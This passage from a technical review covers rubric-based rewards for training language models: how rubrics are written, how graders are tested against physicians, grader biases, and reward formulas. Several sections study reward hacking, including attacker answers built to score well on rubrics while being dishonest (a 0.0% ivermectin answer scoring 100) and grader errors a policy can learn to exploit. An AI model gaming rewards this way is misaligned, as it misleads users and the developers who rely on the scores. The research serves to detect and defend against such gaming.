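Yang and colleagues tested a version of this method with equal weights and found a smaller, less even benefit. This version averaged 72.1%, 2 points above direct prompting. Accuracy on JudgeBench reasoning rose from 53.7% to 67.8%, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.9% to 80.9%. Finer criteria can apparently help a grader find errors in an argument but make it worse at judging whether the answer should have been given at all.

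*RubricHub* (Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts with coarse criteria and refines them. Several models first draft criteria under written principles, the system merges their drafts, and a last step makes the criteria harder to meet so that they separate very good answers from good ones. This produced rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with them scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5. The comparison with GPT-5 doesn't show how much the refinement added over a single draft.

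#### Training the writer and the judge in turn

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes Rubric-ARM, which trains both the rubric writer and the judge rather than only prompting the writer. Both start as 8-billion-parameter Qwen models already trained to imitate existing rubrics and judgements. The judge is trained first on rubrics from a frozen writer, then the writer is trained with the judge frozen, and the two phases repeat. In each phase, the model being trained is rewarded when the judge picks the answer that people preferred.

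Keeping one model fixed while training the other gives the model in training a stable target. The judge is trained first because a writer learns little from a poor judge's verdicts. On ten preference tests, the same base model averaged 58.9% with prompting alone, a writer and judge trained separately averaged 70.1%, and Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%. Training the writer first lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%.

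One test prompt describes armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One competing judge failed to decide, and another chose an answer about real wars. Rubric-ARM's rubric included a hard rule that the answer must directly address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

The advantage did not hold in a test by Yang and colleagues, where Rubric-ARM's writer scored 68.5%, slightly below direct prompting. They conclude that trained writers transfer poorly to new domains, and the results were weak on mathematics and safety. But the test also replaced the judge that the writer had trained with, and the directly prompted rubrics came from a different base model, either of which could explain part of the gap.

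#### Researching the question first

A model can't write a criterion about a fact it doesn't have. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have a model research the question before writing the rubric. The model searches for up to ten rounds, collecting facts, points of disagreement and likely mistakes, and then turns this material into separate criteria.

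They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 prompts, changing only the source of the rubrics. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test research answers and reports, while GPQA is multiple-choice science:

| Source of rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Existing datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 after research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
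| Gemini after research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The policy itself after research | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |

GPT-5's researched rubrics beat the existing ones by half a point or less on the two research tests. That is well within the noise, since another trained model's ResearchQA score varied between 70.4 and 72.6 when only the number of test questions changed. Mei and colleagues describe the existing rubrics as written by experts, but 400 of the 1,000 prompts came from the datasets of Gunjal and colleagues, which use model-written rubrics. The experiment shows that researched rubrics work, but it lacks the most useful comparison, a run in which GPT-5 wrote the rubrics without doing research, so it doesn't show that they work because of the research.

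Searching doesn't prevent errors either. For a prompt about preventing strokes in a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the policy's first rubric rewarded answers that recommended taking warfarin and newer blood thinners together for a period, which contradicts standard practice and could cause bleeding. A grader that applied this rubric perfectly would have rewarded the mistake. After further training, the policy wrote a rubric without the error in the next round. But when Mei and colleagues kept repeating the cycle with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on three research and search tests fell from 51.1 after the third round to 22.7 after the fourth.

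Longer rubrics were not reliably better. Increasing the number of criteria from 5–8 to 40–50 raised the average score on research and search tasks from 48.7 to 50.6 but lowered it on multiple-choice exams from 72.8 to 69.0. Rubrics with 15–25 criteria did worst on both, so these results don't show an ideal length.

### When the prompt is the problem

Some prompts are too open-ended for any method of writing criteria to work well. "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that a rubric must either require an arbitrary selection of topics or use vague words such as "clear". Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, argue that developers should therefore design the prompt and the rubric together.

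Simply narrowing the prompt can make the rubric less useful. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A model told to make the question more specific rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric then required the exact figure and its source. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO got no training signal. In another case, the narrowed prompt asked for a definition from a software-testing glossary, and the rubric rewarded the model for admitting it had no access to the glossary.

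QUBRIC extracts the key points from several strong models' answers to the original prompt, picks one or two, and writes a scenario that requires working them out. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor finds an unusually high reading in an Olympic powerlifter. The rubric could now include criteria for whether the answer ruled out natural causes and considered outside sources of the hormone. Ten of its 13 criteria separated the four sample answers.

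To write the criteria, a model compares a strong answer with one from the policy and looks for what the policy's answer lacks. A filter then keeps only prompts on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 such prompts and compared it with models trained on other versions of the prompts:

| Training prompts | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
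|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Situations without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| Situations built on key points | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Rubric training on the original prompts made the model slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from turning prompts into concrete situations, and the key points raised scores on hard prompts by another 2.9 points. Removing either the filter or the comparison of answers lowered scores on hard prompts by more than 5 points.

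A drawback of the method is that the policy is no longer trained on the broad questions that users ask. The Arena-Hard gains suggest that the skills carry over to such questions, but the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows strict formatting instructions, fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model-written rubrics allow for precise questions that have no answer. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a small set of documents with a question worded to push for a conclusion, and an honest answer has to say that the documents don't support one.

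One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric in which one criterion gave full marks for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant that ivermectin had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric stated 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

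In the main test, a model writes a rubric after seeing the question and the documents, with no hint that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Opus 5 checks its answer against a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must include and must not claim. The rubric fails if Opus 5's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

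Qin and colleagues ran all 11 rubric writers on 150 tasks, and on 45 hard ones chosen because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed there:

| Rubric writer | Failures, 150 tasks | Failures, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
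| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

Newer and larger models generally wrote safer rubrics, but small differences between adjacent models in the table mean little. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, some rubrics failed and others did not on 27 of the tasks.

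The type of task mattered more than the model. For three of the Claude models, 52% to 60% of rubrics failed when the evidence was insufficient, and none failed when the question rested on a false premise. A gap in the evidence is easier to miss than a contradiction in the documents, which is easy to turn into a criterion.

Detailed criteria were sometimes worse than crude ones. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suspect that an attacker can learn from a criterion such as "state the threshold" exactly which false claim to make. Rubrics built from the certificates never failed on the 45 tasks. This result is partly circular, because the same certificates define what counts as dishonest, but it suggests that good rubrics for these tasks are possible.

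Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. Failures on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model checks the answers for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics and attacking answers, Opus 5 found failures in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. The rates also come from a deliberate attack. In a small test without one, Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the rubric was used to score them. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the top-scoring answer was never dishonest. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between these two tests, since there is no deliberate attack but the policy gets many more than five attempts to find what scores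 well.

### Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* uses this kind of attack to improve the rubric. Its method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written directly from the prompt. An attacker model then writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task in an important way, and describes the failure. If the grader gives the answer full marks, a separate judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the failure is real and serious.

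A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that catches the failure. The system accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the new criteria don't exclude good answers. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked the continent.

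On the nine sets of answer pairs, this raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. The best competing method, which refines criteria by comparing strong answers, reached 74.0%. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the attack matters. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible weaknesses without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric is therefore a poor substitute for having it write a bad answer that passes.

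The better rubrics also produced better policies, though by smaller margins. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The weakest model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 15.6 to 24.3 with RubricArmor and to 18.2 with directly written rubrics. The strongest model's score rose from 40.0 to 42.4 with RubricArmor and to 41.7 with directly written rubrics. On difficult HealthBench questions, which the training did not target, RubricArmor gave the highest average for all three models.

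The quality of the repairs depends on how accurately the model identifies failures. In these experiments, the same model wrote the rubric, attacked it, judged the attack and reviewed the repair. If that model treats an absence of trials as a probability of zero, it won't flag the 0.0% answer as a failure, and the faulty criterion will remain in the rubric after every round. Using a different model as the judge, or giving the judge reference documents, would be a sensible precaution for medical and legal prompts.

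## Testing the grader before it is used

Even a repaired rubric gives a useful reward only if the grader applies it correctly. If the grader gives an answer credit for a bleeding warning it doesn't contain, the policy can drop the warning and keep the points. Developers therefore need to test the grader before training starts.

To test the grader, experts read a sample of answers and mark each criterion as met or not met. The grader marks the same answers, and the developers compare the verdicts. At least two experts should mark each answer independently, because a grader that agrees with an expert 75% of the time is poor if experts agree with each other 95% of the time, but good if they agree only 75% of the time.

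### Counting false credits and false refusals

A false credit is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that the answer fails. A false refusal is a verdict of "not met" on a criterion that the answer meets. Overall agreement treats the two errors alike, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose experts judge 1,000 criteria and find 850 met and 150 not met. Two invented graders both agree with them 90% of the time:

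| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Credits given to the 850 met criteria | 825 | 765 |
| Credits given to the 150 unmet criteria | 75 | 15 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 90% |
| False-refusal rate | 3% | 10% |
| False-credit rate | 50% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Grader A gives credit for half of the criteria that answers fail. An answer that includes the bleeding warning earns the points 97% of the time, and one that omits it earns them 50% of the time. With grader B, the figures are 90% and 10%. The training signal comes from the gap between these two rates, which is 47 percentage points for A and 80 for B.

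Kappa and macro F1 both reveal that B is better. Kappa's correction for chance works like this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Grader A and the experts both say "met" so often that chance alone would produce 78% agreement, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.55. Macro F1 scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two results. For each verdict,

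F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the grader gave that verdict correctly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses macro F1 because plain accuracy can mislead when most criteria have the same verdict. Neither measure shows which kind of error is more common, so developers should also look at the false-credit and false-refusal rates, preferably for each criterion.

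A grader should also give the same verdict when it grades the same answer twice. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, that 7.3% of verdicts changed on a second grading. Consistency varies widely between models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* screened 52 possible graders and measured self-consistency over repeated gradings at 96.3% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 75.3% for OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20B. Inconsistent verdicts add noise to the reward, but a consistent grader can still make the same mistake every time.

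### How HealthBench's grader compares with physicians

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark behind many of the results in earlier sections, includes a large test of its grader. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries positive points for something the answer should do or negative points for an error or danger. An answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and −4, an answer that meets all three criteria gets 4 out of 8 points, for a score of 0.5.

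Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. OpenAI used these 34 to test the grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the results. The test has 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with a criterion. Two to five physicians judged each case, giving 60,896 verdicts.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. Because 77.0% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a grader that always gave that verdict would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. Physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and the model's agreement with physicians fell within the same range. *MeditronFO* (2026) applied the same measure to Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while the physicians averaged 0.672 when scored against their colleagues.

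This doesn't mean the models judge medicine better than physicians. A grader that always gives the most common opinion will agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other. A model's errors may also be more systematic than physicians' errors. Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual leniency or strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case, so different physicians' mistakes may partly cancel out over many answers. In training, a single model grades every answer, so any blind spot it has will lead to the same mistake throughout.

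Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly on answers that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding a patient's age or medication list to a prompt could therefore make the answer easier to grade, though the effect would be modest because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

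The bigger limitation is that the test covers only the consensus criteria, and a grader can behave differently on criteria written for a single conversation. These made up 85% of the 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the consensus ones. On the consensus criteria, Gemma gave one OpenAI model a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. A developer who trains on conversation-specific rubrics should have experts check a sample of those criteria too.

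Experts also disagree widely on other medical benchmarks. Two physicians judged 911 criteria for the Japanese version and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared graders with two groups of physicians. GPT-5.1 reached an average macro F1 of 0.759, and the benchmark's own judge model reached 0.826.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) turns such comparisons into a rule for accepting a grader. Three senior physicians judged answers to 159 items, and their majority vote served as the correct verdict. The grader passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the reviewers' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included the reviewers' mean. The second condition is a weak safeguard because a smaller sample widens the interval, making it easier to pass.

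### What Autorubric's tests found

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric grading, and use it to test graders outside medicine. They began with university chemistry, where teaching assistants had marked students' long answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human marks on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on this task, reached 86.8%. A general-purpose grader may therefore be a poor choice if a developer has enough marked answers to train a specialised one.

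Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded reports from three research systems against 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth. Gemini also gave higher scores, with an average of 0.771 for OpenAI's system compared with Claude's 0.620. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, which matters more for GRPO than the absolute scores.

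The third test used CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria. Gemini-3-Flash matched the label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On graded scales, such as those for helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but was within one step in 85% to 93%. A language model also wrote the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement with another model more than agreement with people.

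The choice of grader had a much larger effect than any adjustment to the method:

| Grader on CHARM-100 | Exact agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4% | −0.001 |
| Majority vote of all three | 57.1% | 0.626 |

Adding the two weaker graders to Gemini gave a worse result than using Gemini alone. Repeated votes by the same model raised Gemini's agreement by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. Marked examples and randomly ordered options helped the two stronger graders but hurt Llama. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup once, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the mixed results suggest that developers should test such techniques on their own grader before adopting them.

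### Length, position, self-preference and surface form

Some grading errors depend on features, such as length, that have little to do with whether an answer meets a criterion. The recent evidence about length in rubric graders is indirect. On CHARM-100, Gemini-3-Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long, so a criterion against wordiness would rarely lower the policy's reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, answers to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000 during training, close to the maximum. Some of that growth may have been useful detail, since a longer answer can meet more criteria.

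A rubric grader that reads only one answer can still show position bias if its instructions list the possible scores, because it may favour a score for its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six models with five score options, rotating the order so that an unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-oss-20B favoured the first position, and the larger GPT-oss-120B chose the positions almost equally often.

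The bias remained with only two options. When one instruction covered several criteria, their order also affected scores. Reordering the options changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders removes much of this error for strongly biased graders. Averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging over ten.

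Self-preference is a particular concern for systems such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, which grade their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures it on criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a unit test. The paper divides a model's false-credit rate on its own answers by its rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On coding tests, the ratio was above 1 for 10 of 12 models and reached 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on these tests, at 97%, so its large ratio reflects a small number of errors.

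On HealthBench, where a majority vote of five models served as the reference, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, but a few models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly than those of others. Criteria with negative points and those about communication or emergency referrals were the most affected. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of different models reduced the bias without removing it, and that the bias was much worse when a grader compared two answers directly, as Kimi K2's critic does.

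Good formatting and a confident style can also lead a grader to prefer a worse answer. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to choose between answers, then tested them on 300 pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse answer looks more polished. The model based on Tülu 3 chose correctly 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing, and the one based on Qwen3 did so 61.0% of the time. A grader's success on ordinary pairs may therefore depend partly on good answers also looking good.

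### Training a better grader

The simplest way to improve a grader is to give it less to judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe a system from Huawei for questions about images, such as reading a chart or solving a geometry problem. The system handles each criterion in one of two ways:

- For a checkable criterion, such as whether the answer gives the right time, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer and a program compares it with the target. The model never sees the target, so it can't copy the right value from there.
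- For a fuzzy criterion, such as whether the answer explains the same idea as a reference in different words, the language model reads the reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

The grader doesn't receive the image either. If it did, it might solve the problem itself and credit the answer for a conclusion the answer doesn't contain.

To train this grader, Yu and colleagues had several frontier models apply the rubrics to sampled answers and took the median score on each criterion as the correct one, which limits the effect of one model's unusual score. They trained the grader on about 58,000 criteria with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the median scores and extracted values in a valid format.

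Accuracy per criterion rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Imitating the frontier models' outputs was enough to reach 94.3%, so most of the gain came from teaching the grader to follow the procedure. These figures measure agreement with those models, so a mistake that most of the models share would go undetected.

Yu and colleagues also tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table shows how often it gave false credit, and how this changed when they removed a safeguard:

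| | Full system | Grader sees the targets | No program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| False credit, no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| False credit, wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| False credit, written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The version without a program check looks slightly better than the full system on ordinary answers, but it gives more false credit to every type of bad answer in the table. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would have kept the worse grader. Even the full system gave credit for 18.0% of the criteria in answers written to fool it.

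Policies trained with the complete system averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The system also changed how it combined the verdicts, so the difference can't be attributed to the grader alone.

A more accurate grader can still make mistakes if it follows a bad rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara had the Tülu and Qwen3 models write their own rubrics for the 300 pairs with a polished but worse answer. GPT-5 rated these rubrics, partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one. The Qwen3 grader's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.7% with a highly rated rubric and fell to 49.3% with a poorly rated one, well below its accuracy with no rubric.

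C2 trains the grader to recognise misleading rubrics. For each pair of answers with a known human preference, a model writes 16 rubrics. The system measures how far each rubric moves the model's judgement towards or away from the preferred answer, then keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. It uses DPO to train a rubric writer on these pairs of rubrics. It trains the grader with GRPO, giving one reward for choosing the preferred answer and another for correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, if the grader labels a rubric misleading, it judges the answers without one.

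When nine out of ten rubrics were poor, the Qwen3 grader trained with C2 was right 70% of the time, while an ordinary grader that followed every rubric was right 52% of the time. On four standard preference tests, C2 raised the Qwen3 grader's average from 74.7% to 78.5%, as high as it scored with rubrics from a model four times as large. C2 raised the weaker Tülu grader's average from 55.0% to 58.3%, but rubrics from a larger model raised it to 70.4%. A weak grader therefore gains more from good rubrics than from learning to doubt bad ones, and Kawabata and Sugawara note that a weak grader may reject useful rubrics.

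Rejecting a rubric also has a cost that these tests barely touch, because the grader loses any expert knowledge that the criteria contained.

### How much error training tolerates

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* tested how much a grader's accuracy matters for the policy trained with it. The researchers trained policies with off-the-shelf graders and compared the results. The paper's subtitle describes training as "robust to erroneous rewards", where the errors are the graders' usual mistakes rather than ones the researchers introduced.

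The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All three trained on HealthBench, and the largest also trained on the legal and financial questions of PRBench. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt. The experiments used twelve graders, though some runs failed for cost or technical reasons.

Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as the reference, both for measuring the graders' errors and for scoring the finished policies. They were not a perfect standard, since all three agreed on only 81.5% of 454 criteria. The table shows selected results on difficult HealthBench prompts. Precision is the share of a grader's credits that the reference models confirmed, and recall is the share of met criteria that the grader credited:

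| Grader used in training | Precision | Recall | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
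| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy improved even when the grader made many errors. With Qwen3 Next 80B as the grader, the policy's score rose from 0.16 to 0.29, although 43% of the credits were wrong by the reference models' standard. LFM2 agreed with the reference models on barely half of all verdicts. Training with it improved the largest policy slightly but made the two smaller ones worse.

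Smaller policies were less tolerant on a broader set that included easier HealthBench prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.29 on this set before training. Training with 3 of the 11 graders raised its score, and training with 7 lowered it. The paper's title is therefore too optimistic for small models.

Accuracy also did not predict which grader would work best. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had the same F1 of 0.76 on the difficult prompts, but training with Gemma more than doubled the largest policy's score, while training with Qwen3 8B halved it. It is unknown why F1 did not predict this difference. One possible factor is that F1 weights all criteria equally, regardless of whether an error changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt, which is what GRPO learns from. The researchers also measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which can't show how a grader handles the different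 answers a policy writes later in training.

Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across the medical, legal and financial tests, policies trained with Gemma as the grader averaged only 1 point below the best policy in each comparison. But the researchers picked this grader after seeing the results, and they didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation. They also never trained a policy with Opus or the other two reference models, so the study doesn't show that a cheap grader matches a frontier one for training.

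Random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate. Suppose a grader reverses each verdict with probability e, whatever the answer contains. An answer then gets the points for a criterion with probability 1 − e if it meets the criterion and e if it doesn't, a gap of 1 − 2e. When e is 20%, the gap is still 60 percentage points in favour of the better answer, and the noise averages out over many answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites an earlier experiment on coding tasks in which randomly reversing up to 20% of test results changed the final score by only about 1 point.

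Errors that a policy can learn to trigger don't average out. For example, a grader might credit the bleeding warning whenever an answer contains the word "caution". If few early answers use the word, the grader will look accurate in a test. But answers that use it will consistently score higher, so training will make both the word and the false credits more common. The natural errors in the study may have included some like this, but the researchers didn't test for them separately, and the reference models could have shared the same weakness. The tolerance they found may therefore not hold for exploitable errors. Developers can look for such errors before training by adding deliberately bad answers to the test sample, as Yu and colleagues did, and measuring the false-credit rate on those answers alone.

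## Turning verdicts on criteria into a training signal

GRPO needs one number per answer, so the training system has to combine the grader's verdicts on the separate criteria. The formula determines which failures an answer can offset by meeting other criteria, and how often answers to the same prompt get different rewards.

### Formulas and a worked example

The standard formula is a weighted average of the verdicts:

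R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and s_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding pitfalls, which are mistakes that might appear in answers to the prompt.

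Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question has one criterion of each kind. The essential one is to warn about bleeding, the important one is to suggest asking a pharmacist, and the optional one is to say how soon a painkiller usually works. The pitfall is claiming that a single tablet would be fatal. The policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Essential | Important | Optional | Pitfall avoided | Reward | Advantage |
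|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.893 | +0.68 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.643 | −0.32 |
| C | Yes | No | No | No | 0.357 | −1.48 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.000 | +1.12 |

Suppose the grader wrongly marks C as meeting the important and optional criteria. C's reward rises to 0.714, above B's. C's advantage rises from −1.48 to −0.69, while B's falls from −0.32 to −1.20, even though the grader judged B correctly. In GRPO, a grading error on one answer changes the advantages of all the others in the group.

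Some rubrics, like HealthBench's, give mistakes negative weights instead. Rao and Callison-Burch use this version in Autorubric:

R = clip(Σ w_i s_i / Σ positive w_i)

The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each mistake.

Giving the pitfall a weight of −0.8 changes the four correct rewards to 0.85, 0.50, 0.10 and 1.00. The advantages stay the same because GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference, so the two versions differ in training only when a reward is clipped. An answer that meets no criterion and makes the mistake would score −0.4, which is clipped to 0, the same reward as an answer that meets no criterion but avoids the mistake. A positive weight for avoiding the pitfall gives these two answers different rewards, but it also gives an empty answer 0.286.

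With either formula, a developer can see which criteria lowered an answer's score, but the training algorithm receives only the total. In the example, the important and optional criteria together weigh as much as the essential one, so an answer that gave the warning and avoided the pitfall but met no other criteria would score 0.643, the same as B.

Alternatively, the grader can read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues found worked better than the weighted sum. The grader can then consider how the criteria interact, for example by treating a good explanation as worthless if the advice it supports is wrong. But nobody can see which criterion lowered the rating or check that the grader respected the weights. Ties are also common because there are only ten possible scores.

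Zhang and colleagues average the scores on general criteria, such as safety and formatting, separately from the scores on prompt-specific ones, then add the two averages with fixed weights. A long prompt-specific rubric therefore can't reduce the weight of the safety criteria.

### Why minor criteria can outvote an essential one

In the example, B omits the bleeding warning but still scores higher than C, which includes it, because a weighted sum lets an answer make up for any failure by meeting enough other criteria.

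Training makes the problem worse because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. A policy can learn to remind people to drink water long before it can reliably recognise an emergency, so if the two criteria have equal weights, learning to give the reminder is the quicker way to a higher reward.

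Before any training, the researchers measured this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

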